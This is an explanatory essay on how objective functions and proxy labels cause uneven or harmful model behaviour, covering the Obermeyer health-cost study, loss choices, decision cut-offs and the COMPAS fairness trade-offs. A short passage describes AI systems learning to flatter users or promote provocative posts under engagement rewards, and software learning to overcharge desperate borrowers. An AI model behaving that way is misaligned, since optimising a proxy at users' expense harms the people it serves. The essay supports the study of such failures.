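# Learning bias from objective functions: how proxy goals such as engagement produce uneven performance and harmful behaviour

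## What an objective function is and what "learning bias" means

In machine learning, an objective function is the number that training lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward). A model gets better at whatever the number measures, which is seldom exactly what its builders wanted. For instance, a social network may want satisfied users but train its software on engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time. A badly chosen objective can make a system work worse for some people than for others, or lead it to produce flattering, divisive or abusive output. The term "learning bias" comes from research on uneven performance and applies only loosely to harmful output.

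### How training works

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) explains the steps of building a model using the example of a lender that wants software to judge loan applications. The lender gathers records of, say, 1,000 past borrowers. Each record holds features (income, occupation, debt history) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid the loan. The lender trains the model on 600 records, uses 100 to compare candidate versions, and keeps 300 for a final test.

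The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. It turns a borrower's features into a probability of repayment, p. A loss then scores that probability against the label. The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is cross-entropy, which equals −log p if the borrower repaid and −log(1 − p) if the borrower defaulted. A prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 when the borrower repays and about 2.30 when the borrower defaults, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training averages the loss over all 600 borrowers:

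L = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss₆₀₀) / 600

It then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect L, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

Because L is an average over all borrowers, it weights each group by its size. Suppose 540 of the 600 borrowers live in towns and 60 in the countryside. Then L is 0.9 times the average loss for town borrowers plus 0.1 times the average loss for rural ones. An adjustment that lowers the town average by 0.02 and raises the rural average by 0.10 changes L by −0.018 + 0.010, or −0.008. Training makes this adjustment because it reduces L, even though nobody at the lender decided that rural applicants matter less.

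Some systems are trained without labels. In reinforcement learning, the model takes an action and receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The lender could let software set each applicant's interest rate and use the interest collected as its reward. There is no record of the correct rate for any applicant, so the software tries various rates and gradually favours those that earn more interest. It is less constrained than the repayment model and can arrive at behaviour that no one demonstrated or had in mind.

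### Target and proxy

A lender wants to know who is creditworthy, but no database records this directly. Creditworthiness is the target, meaning what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. Suresh and Guttag call the target a "construct" and give the credit score as a typical proxy for creditworthiness.

The repayment label is a proxy too. A borrower who defaulted after a factory closed may be a good risk today, and people whom the lender turned away have no repayment record with it. So the lender substitutes a recorded outcome for creditworthiness, and then an average loss for good lending decisions. A low loss is evidence that the predictions fit the labels, but not that the labels fit the target or that the lender has picked a good cut-off for approval. Applicants will mind refusals of people who would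 have repaid, while the lender may worry more about approving people who won't repay.

### Learning bias among seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag define learning bias as bias that arises when "modeling choices amplify performance disparities across different examples in the data". The modelling choice enlarges a disparity that may well have started elsewhere. Their main example is the choice of objective function. A team that pursues overall accuracy can damage another aim, such as even treatment of groups, and a classifier trained on cross-entropy may produce more false positives than its setting can tolerate. They also note that making a model private or small can reduce its accuracy on under-represented cases.

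Their framework has seven sources of harm, here applied to the lender:

- Historical bias: the records are accurate, but they describe a world in which past exclusion left some families poorer.
- Representation bias: the records contain too few applicants of some kind.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what it should represent, or a poorer one for some groups.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups for whom the same fact means different things, as irregular income does for a seasonal worker and a salaried one.
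- Learning bias: the objective, or another modelling choice, widens the gaps in performance.
- Evaluation bias: the test data or the chosen metric misses some of the people who will apply.
- Deployment bias: staff use the score for a job it was not built for, such as screening tenants.

Two invented cases in the same paper show why the distinction matters. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the training data had too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. A colleague builds a model to rate job candidates from their résumés, using scores that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. It rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more records of women, but the gap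 does not change.

The heart-attack data had a sampling problem. There were too few records, but each was sound, so every new one gave the model something true to learn from. In the hiring data, the assessors' scores were biased, and more records with the same bias could only teach the model to imitate the assessors more exactly. It is therefore useful to check whether new records would be labelled correctly before paying for more data.

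The objective is not the cause in either case. Suresh and Guttag say that a remedy for learning bias should target the objective and the learning process. They also say that their categories can overlap. The rural borrowers are an example. Having only 60 rural records is representation bias, and averaging the loss so that every borrower counts equally worsens the effect of this shortage, which is learning bias. A more even sample would help with both.

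### Is bias only a data problem?

The framework appeared after a public dispute. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) had described a system that takes a blurred photograph of a face and searches for a sharp, realistic face that would look the same when blurred. In June 2020 a Twitter user gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI at Facebook, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased," according to The Gradient's account of the exchange. He said the system drew on a network trained mostly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in machine learning, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

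LeCun denied making that reduction and listed five causes of societal bias in these systems: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the result, so the disagreement was narrower than the slogans suggested. He argued that data had become the primary source of bias, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs and designers no longer build in their assumptions by hand. On this view, the most efficient fix was to equalise how often each category appears during training. Another participant, Alex Rubinsteyn, answered that this is also an algorithmic choice. That seems right, because if the lender counts every rural borrower nine times, town and country get equal weight in L without any new records.

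Part of the argument also arose because "bias" has two meanings. In learning theory, "inductive bias" means the assumptions that let a model generalise to cases it has not seen. A simple loan model might assume that each extra thousand dollars of income moves the score by the same amount. Without some such assumption, nobody could infer anything about applicant 601 from the first 600. Inductive bias is therefore necessary, unlike learning bias, which is a harm. The computer scientist Charles Isbell brought up inductive bias during the exchange, and LeCun replied that he had been talking about something else.

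PULSE's makers added a section to their paper that did not settle the dispute over what caused its bias. The cause might lie in the face-generating network, in the limits they had placed on the search, or in a search procedure that missed faces of people of colour it could have found. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, then ran something close to a controlled test, with cats and dogs in place of people. They trained an image generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, blurred some test pictures, and counted how many animals PULSE and a rival method, posterior sampling, reconstructed as the wrong species. Posterior sampling picks a sharp image at random in proportion to how probable it is given the blurred one. They then repeated the test with a generator trained on equal numbers of each species. At 8 by 8 pixels, the finest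 resolution they tried, the errors were as follows.

| Method | Cats in training data | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 20% | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| Posterior sampling | 20% | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| PULSE | 50% | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 |
| Posterior sampling | 50% | 119 of 500 | 146 of 500 |

LeCun's prediction holds up well here, since balanced data removed most of the imbalance in PULSE's errors, though at a resolution of a single pixel it still got 319 cats wrong against 183 dogs. Yet on the same skewed data, choosing the output by posterior sampling instead cut the share of cats lost from 81% to 56%, while raising the share of dogs lost from 2% to 12%. The two rates are still far from equal because posterior sampling evens out the number of errors in each group, and the same number of errors makes a higher error rate in a smaller group.

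Jalal and colleagues explain the amplification with a short calculation. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and the blur is so heavy that even the most cat-like smudge is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that such a smudge is a dog is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that aims to be right as often as possible will therefore answer "dog" for this smudge and every other one. The goal of maximum accuracy turns a 20% minority in the data into 0% of the output. The experiment varied the rule for picking an image after training, not the training loss, so it supports the general claim about design choices better than any claim about one loss function.

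*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) makes the general claim, and Suresh and Guttag cite it for their definition of learning bias. It disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data and adds no harm of its own. Hooker argues that resampling or reweighting the data is costly and requires the team to know in advance which sensitive features matter, and to have full labels for those features and their proxies. A lender that never recorded where its borrowers live, for example, cannot reweight its data between urban and rural borrowers. Design choices such as how long to train also affect accuracy for under-represented groups, and changing them may be cheaper than comprehensive data collection.

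There is still a strong case for looking first to the data to explain uneven performance, and some of the best evidence comes from lending. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the anonymised credit files of 50 million Americans to mortgage and demographic records. They found that a widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, by 7% to 9% on a standard measure of predictive power. They trained separate models for each group and gave the disadvantaged groups more weight in the loss function, but neither change did much to close the gap. Differences in the credit files themselves, such as having few loans or a short history, explained roughly half of it. In their simulation of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would shrink the disparity in approval rates by about half.

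Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) give a theoretical basis for this result in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They split the difference in error between two groups into three parts. The first comes from having too few samples and shrinks as more are added. The second comes from a model too rigid to fit both groups and shrinks with a more flexible model. The third is noise, the variation in the outcome that no model could predict from the recorded variables, and only new variables can reduce it. Where noise differs between groups, they prove that no model can equalise the errors without either further information or predictions worse than the best available. A lender in that position that collects no new information can therefore equalise errors by changing its loss function only if it makes predictions worse for some applicants.

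Hooker's argument still holds in a more modest form. Model design can widen a gap, and changing the design can sometimes narrow it, but how much of a particular gap it explains has to be measured case by case. The objective also should not get all the attention among design choices. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) criticises fairness research for focusing on a few points, including the optimisation function, and neglecting the many other decisions that go into a system.

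### Two different failures

In all of these cases, a model works less well for some people than for others, but an objective can also do damage when the model works equally well for everyone. In *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter prompted by the same dispute, Andrew Ng imagines a system that helps payday lenders optimise their interest rates, with unbiased data and a model that discriminates against no one. Ng notes that such a lender in California can charge 459% interest on a $100 loan for 14 days. Software rewarded for the interest it collects could predict every group's behaviour with the same accuracy and still learn to charge the most desperate borrowers the most, because this proxy leaves out borrowers' welfare.

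Engagement can fail in the same way. A feed rewarded for clicks may learn to promote provocative posts, and a chatbot may learn to flatter users if it is rewarded for long conversations. Commentators have also blamed such an objective for the abuse Microsoft's Tay chatbot posted in 2016, but this claim needs checking against the record.

Suresh and Guttag's definition of learning bias covers uneven performance but, as written, not harmful behaviour that a system learns by optimising a proxy. In their scheme, a reward that measures the wrong thing would be closer to measurement bias. Calling the harmful behaviour "learning bias" therefore uses the term more broadly than they did. The broader use is defensible because in both cases training optimised the specified objective and people were harmed, but the two failures require different evidence. Investigators find uneven performance by comparing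 error rates between groups. To find harm learned from a proxy, they have to measure the target separately and see whether it stalls or falls while the proxy rises.

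## Choosing what to predict: when the recorded quantity stands in for the wanted one

Whoever chooses the label decides what the model will become good at. This choice deserves the first check, because tests that use the same labels cannot reveal that they are the wrong ones. The check has four steps:

1. Name the target. What would an ideal model tell the person who makes the decision?
2. Name the recorded quantity, meaning the exact column of the database that the model will predict.
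3. Ask how the gap between the two differs by group. Which people could score high on one and low on the other?
4. Compare candidate labels before training the final model. Rank past cases by each label and see who comes out on top.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, set out a longer version of this procedure for health-care organisations. The second step can be harder than it sounds. In their running example, the person in charge of a "risk engine" says that it predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. They list other mismatches from their work with hospitals, insurers and public agencies, including these:

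| Use | Wanted | Recorded | Why the gap may differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating, and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance at the same severity |
| Clinic scheduling | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to attending |
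| Preventive care | New onset of a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |

It also helps to ask why the target is missing from the database. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure but hasn't, such as a detailed assessment of health needs. In the second case, a team can weigh the cost of collecting the data against the harm of not having it.

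### A perfect model of the wrong quantity

Suppose a health system has 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B. The groups are equally ill. In each, 20 patients have one chronic condition, 20 have two, and so on up to five. But patients in group B have more trouble getting appointments, so the system spends $1,500 a year per condition on them and $2,000 on patients in group A.

| Conditions | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
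|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

The system has 40 places on an extra-care programme and wants to give them to the sickest patients. It trains a model to predict each patient's cost next year, and every prediction is exactly right. The 40 highest predictions are for the patients who cost $10,000 and $8,000, all of whom belong to group A. Group B gets no places, although 20 of its members have five conditions and half of the patients chosen have only four. Ranking by number of conditions would have chosen 20 people from each group.

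If a patient has N conditions and spending per condition in the patient's group is k, the patient's cost is C = kN. A patient with predicted cost C therefore has C/k conditions, so when two patients have the same predicted cost, the one from the group with the lower k is sicker. Spending per condition is $2,000 in group A and $1,500 in group B, so a patient from group B has four thirds as many conditions as a patient from group A with the same score. At a score of $6,000, the patient from group A has three conditions and the patient from group B has four.

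The usual repairs would not fix this. More records would show the same costs. Giving group B more weight in the loss has no effect, because the loss is already zero for both groups. Hiding group membership from the model would not help if last year's spending is among the features, because the model can infer the group from spending per condition. Comparing error rates would show no difference between the groups. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, make the general point that when training and test data are mislabelled in the same way, the performance figures measure how well the model predicts the label and hide its mistakes about the true outcome.

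A model that predicted cost less accurately would choose patients better. Given only each patient's number of conditions, it would predict $1,750 per condition for everyone. It would be wrong about the cost of all 200 patients, but it would rank them by illness and fill the programme with 20 from each group.

### Cost in place of need: the 2019 study

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial product. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. According to industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

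The study covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had access to the algorithm's objective, which outsiders seldom see for commercial algorithms, as well as its inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health.

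They compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses is also a proxy, since a patient must see a doctor to get one, so the team also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores. These measurements also exist only for people who come in, as the playbook acknowledges, but the agreement among several imperfect measures is better evidence of the difference than any one of them alone.

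Judged by cost, which it was trained to predict, the algorithm treated the groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The disparity arose because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and on mistrust and unequal treatment by doctors, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

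One simulation expressed the disparity as a number of places by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict, so the 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of the share a fair algorithm would produce, although people often quote it as the latter.

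### What changed when the label changed

The team then trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same features and training procedure and differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

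| Label | Black share of this group | Share of everyone's total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

All of the labels seem reasonable, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The top group's share of total costs falls by about a quarter, so the last label is worse for finding expensive patients. But the group's share of avoidable costs, which care management mainly aims to prevent, hardly changes. A hospital that judged the models only by their accuracy on total cost would have rejected the chronic-conditions model, even though predicting total cost was not the programme's real purpose.

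Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationally and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the label, to an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a trial, and the paper describes a wider rollout only as a goal.

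### Evidence since then

The study describes one product and data that are now more than ten years old, but cost is still used as a label. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), on risk prediction by language models, uses a synthetic version of the same records and again takes cost as the outcome, while calling it an imperfect proxy for need. It also points out that enrolment can change a patient's later costs, so the model should predict the expected cost without enrolment. If the programme works, the patients it helped will have low recorded costs, and a model trained on those records may score similar patients as needing no help.

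Cost is a suitable label for some purposes. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that an insurer setting prices has good reason to predict spending, but that the same prediction may be the wrong criterion for deciding who would benefit from care. The first step of the check is therefore to ask what decision the prediction will inform.

Tax enforcement involves a similar choice. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the US Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not observe race. Part of the disparity arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of this part to a policy of looking for overclaimed refundable credits ahead of other kinds of noncompliance. If the selection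 algorithm targeted total underreported tax and the number of claimants audited stayed the same, fewer of those audited would be Black and the audits would uncover more noncompliance, though each would cost more. Overclaimed credits are a real loss to the government, but they are a narrower target than a tax authority would presumably want.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a measure that estimates how many examples a small network needs to learn what the patients in a group look like. The researchers applied it to 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records. When total cost defined who was at high risk, the values for Black and White patients in that category differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. With chronic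 conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AEquity can flag a suspicious label before anyone trains a full model. But a label could pick out similar patients in both groups and still miss the target equally badly for both, so the method cannot replace the first step.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns against relying on a single proxy even for testing, because the result can depend heavily on which proxy the team picks. It proposes testing a model against several acceptable proxies and also against something it ought not to predict, such as race or a different outcome. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends a "proxy audit" before deployment to check what the label measures and for whom, followed by regular reports on who enrols. The reports matter because language, trust and ease of contact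 affect who takes up a place, even if the offers are fair.

### How teams settle on a label

Few teams start with a clear target and then choose a label to match it. Passi and Barocas describe a project at a company they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. One of them worked as a data scientist at its parent company for six months. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the staff agreed that a good lead was one that a dealer would finance. The obvious label was the dealers' own decisions, but few dealers shared them. Market research suggested that a credit score above 500 greatly improved an applicant's chances, so the team decided to predict whether a lead's score was above 500 instead. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and many were ranges, such as 476 to 525, that straddled the cut-off.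 The models did little better than chance at separating these cases, and the company halted the project.

By that point, a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for quality. Each substitution had a sensible reason, but together they changed who would benefit. Matching people to dealers by past decisions would have given nearly everyone some chance of a loan, but it would also have repeated any prejudices the dealers had. The 500 cut-off would have excluded people with lower scores whom some dealers had been willing to finance, though it might also have introduced dealers to applicants unlike their usual ones. Passi and Barocas do not say which version is fairer, but they report that the staff never openly debated the question and that the available data and the cost of buying more had a much greater influence on the outcome.

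Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, heard similar accounts from 15 data scientists in health care and education. The interviewees often tolerated doubts about whether a label measured the right thing, but several had fixed minimums for accuracy. One who was predicting complications of diabetes switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The stakes were low because the project was meant to demonstrate a method. But routinely switching targets for this reason favours whatever is easiest to predict, and in the example of the 200 patients, cost was perfectly predictable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before the work begins.

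One of their interviewees, a data scientist working on reading software, also had a good way to cope with a target that is expensive to measure. The team had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools, so it used pupils' performance in an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability and checked it against those scores. A hospital could do the same by assessing the needs of a few hundred patients and seeing which label agrees best with the assessments in each group.

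The wanted quantity may also have no single definition. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, take the example of a university that wants to predict "student success", which could mean grades, later salary, the respect of fellow students or something else. Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. If the university defines success by first-year grades and uses the predictions to award places or financial aid, it may disadvantage those students more than if it had used second-year grades. If it uses the same predictions to decide who gets extra support, those students may benefit. Fazelpour and Danks add that people with different values can often accept the same policy, but different values almost always imply different objective functions. If a committee agrees to predict "student success" without defining it, the person who writes the training code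 has to choose a definition.

### Is this learning bias at all?

All of this could be classed as measurement bias, one of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm, because the fault lies in a poor label. Most of the literature takes this view. The playbook relates the problem to measurement bias, and a review of AI in heart medicine, *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, classes inadequate proxies as a type of it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise attributes the fault in the 2019 case to the mismatch between target and proxy, not to the model in the usual sense. The successful repair supports this view, since Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label and left the training procedure alone.

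The objection is correct as a matter of classification. In the example of the 200 patients, the $500 gap in spending per condition existed before anyone trained a model. The fixed number of places, not the loss function, made the final result more lopsided than the spending, with 40 places for one group and none for the other.

The objective still contributes to the harm. The error is in the label, but the objective trains the model to reproduce it. The cruder model ranked patients correctly only because it fitted the costs poorly. The loss compares predictions with the label, so changing the label changes the objective, even if the formula stays the same. The distinction between label and objective matters most when choosing a remedy. Reserving 20 places for each group would fix the example, but only because the groups are equally ill, which nobody could learn from the costs.

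## Reading the assumptions in a loss function

Who gets good predictions depends on the loss function as well as on whether the labels are correct. The loss determines how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised during training, and the standard losses differ widely in these penalties.

### Mean, median or something lower

A hospital wants to predict how many days its patients will stay. Three patients with identical records stayed 1, 2 and 9 days. The model has to predict the same number for all three, and the best number depends on the loss.

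| Loss | Cost of a mistake | Best single prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The miss in days, squared | 4 days (the mean) |
| Absolute error | The miss in days | 2 days (the median) |
| Absolute percentage error | The miss as a share of the actual stay | 1 day |

Total squared error is smallest when the misses above and below the prediction cancel out, which happens at the mean. Under absolute error, raising the prediction by an hour adds an hour of error for every patient below it and removes an hour for every patient above it, so the best prediction is the middle patient's stay. Percentage error divides the miss on the longest stay by nine, so underestimating long stays adds relatively little to the total. Businesses often use it, although *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) warns that it tends to favour severe underforecasts.

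Each number suits some purpose. A manager planning beds needs the mean, because three such patients will fill 12 bed-days. A patient who asks how long people usually stay may prefer the median. If the longest stay were 90 days, the mean would rise to 31, but the median would still be 2. If most of the very long stays belong to one group, such as patients with nobody at home to look after them, a hospital that plans by the median will run short of beds because it underestimates how long those patients stay.

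The loss used in training should also match the one used in testing. Squared error rewards forecasters for reporting the mean, while absolute error rewards them for reporting the median. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) therefore calls it incoherent to collect means and score them by absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* advises telling forecasters in advance either the loss or which statistic to report.

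### Probabilities and the price of a mistake

For yes-or-no questions, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose 80% of borrowers with a certain record repay. Predicting 0.9 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.545, and predicting 0.7 gives 0.526. The minimum, 0.500, comes from predicting 0.8.

A probability is not yet a decision. Suresh and Guttag treat the choice of cut-off as a separate step after training, and the right cut-off depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, c_FP the cost of treating a healthy patient (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of leaving a sick one untreated (a false negative). Treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and no treatment has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Treating is therefore cheaper when

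p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of being ill. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hospital treats none of them and misses about 20 cases, which is as bad as 180 false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.1, it treats everyone and causes about 80 false alarms.

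When a classifier trained on cross-entropy produces too many false positives, the team may be able to fix this by raising the cut-off without retraining, provided that the predicted probabilities are accurate around the new cut-off. To choose that cut-off, someone has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is, and for whom, because this can't be learned from the data.

### One setting for two groups

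A loss also adds up mistakes across people, which can hurt a minority even when every label is right. Imagine a tablet maker that must ship one default text size. For 90% of users the best setting is 0, the standard size, and for the 10% with poor eyesight it is 10. At a shared setting v, the average squared error is

0.9 × v² + 0.1 × (10 − v)²

The slope of this curve is 2v − 2, so the minimum is at v = 1. The table compares that with two other choices, using squared error to measure everyone's loss.

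| Shared setting | What leads to it | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absolute error | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | Squared error | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | Squared error, with equal weight for each group | 25 | 25 | 25 |

No shared setting suits both groups. Training with squared error moves the setting slightly toward the minority, while training with absolute error doesn't move it at all. Weighting the groups equally closes the gap between them, as would training for the worst-off group, but it makes the majority's loss 25 times as large.

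Collecting more data would not help here. If the company surveyed a million users instead of a thousand, 90% of them would still want 0 and the best shared setting would still be 1. A more flexible model helps only if the records contain something that distinguishes the groups. If users are asked about their eyesight during setup, a model that can give different people different settings will choose 0 and 10, and everyone's loss will fall to zero. Without such information, even the most flexible model will predict 1 for everyone, and Chen and colleagues call the remaining error noise.

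More data does help when the model can tell the groups apart but has seen few people from one of them. If individual preferences vary a little, five users with poor eyesight might average 8 or 12, but several hundred would bring the estimate close to 10.

The shared text size is a case of aggregation bias. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this bias with research on the tweets of young people involved with gangs in Chicago, where general language software could mistake a local rapper's lyrics for threats. Community members who knew the local usage could interpret the posts correctly. Making a model ignore group membership is unlikely to fix this, because the model has to treat the same words differently depending on who uses them.

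### The COMPAS dispute

A model's predictions can be about equally reliable for two groups while its mistakes still fall unevenly. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and looked for new arrests within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

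| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate: share of everyone rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value: share of those rated higher risk who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested who were rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
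| False negative rate: share of those rearrested who were rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe answered that the rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten people who received it in each group were rearrested. ProPublica replied that this is how the tool's customers, mainly judges, see it, and that a wrongly classified defendant sees it very differently.

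Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Dividing their number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

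FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Suppose the predictive value is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% for both groups. With reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rates would be 42% and 26%. If a redesign equalised the false positive rates at 30% and kept the predictive value at 60%, the tool would miss 57% of Black reoffenders and 30% of white ones.

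Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
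- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't, and suppose x and y are the same across groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x + y) = y. Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p satisfies this equation, so two groups with different base rates cannot both satisfy it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so settling for near-equality does not avoid the problem. Replacing the software with human judges does not avoid it either, because the theorem applies to any way of assigning scores.

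Choosing a loss tends to settle this question by default. Cross-entropy favours calibrated probabilities, and applying one cut-off to them holds everyone to the same standard of risk but is likely to produce unequal error rates across groups. Separate cut-offs for each group could bring the error rates closer together, but two defendants with the same estimated risk could then be treated differently. A team can defend either choice, but should make it deliberately.

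The harm from unequal error rates depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating lengthens detention by a fixed amount, the average difference in detention between the groups is that amount times the difference in their error rates. In Broward County, 30 extra days in jail for each higher-risk rating would mean an average of 6.4 more days for Black defendants who were not rearrested than for white ones. If the rating led to drug treatment or other help instead, the same gap would mean more help for Black defendants who turned out not to need it.

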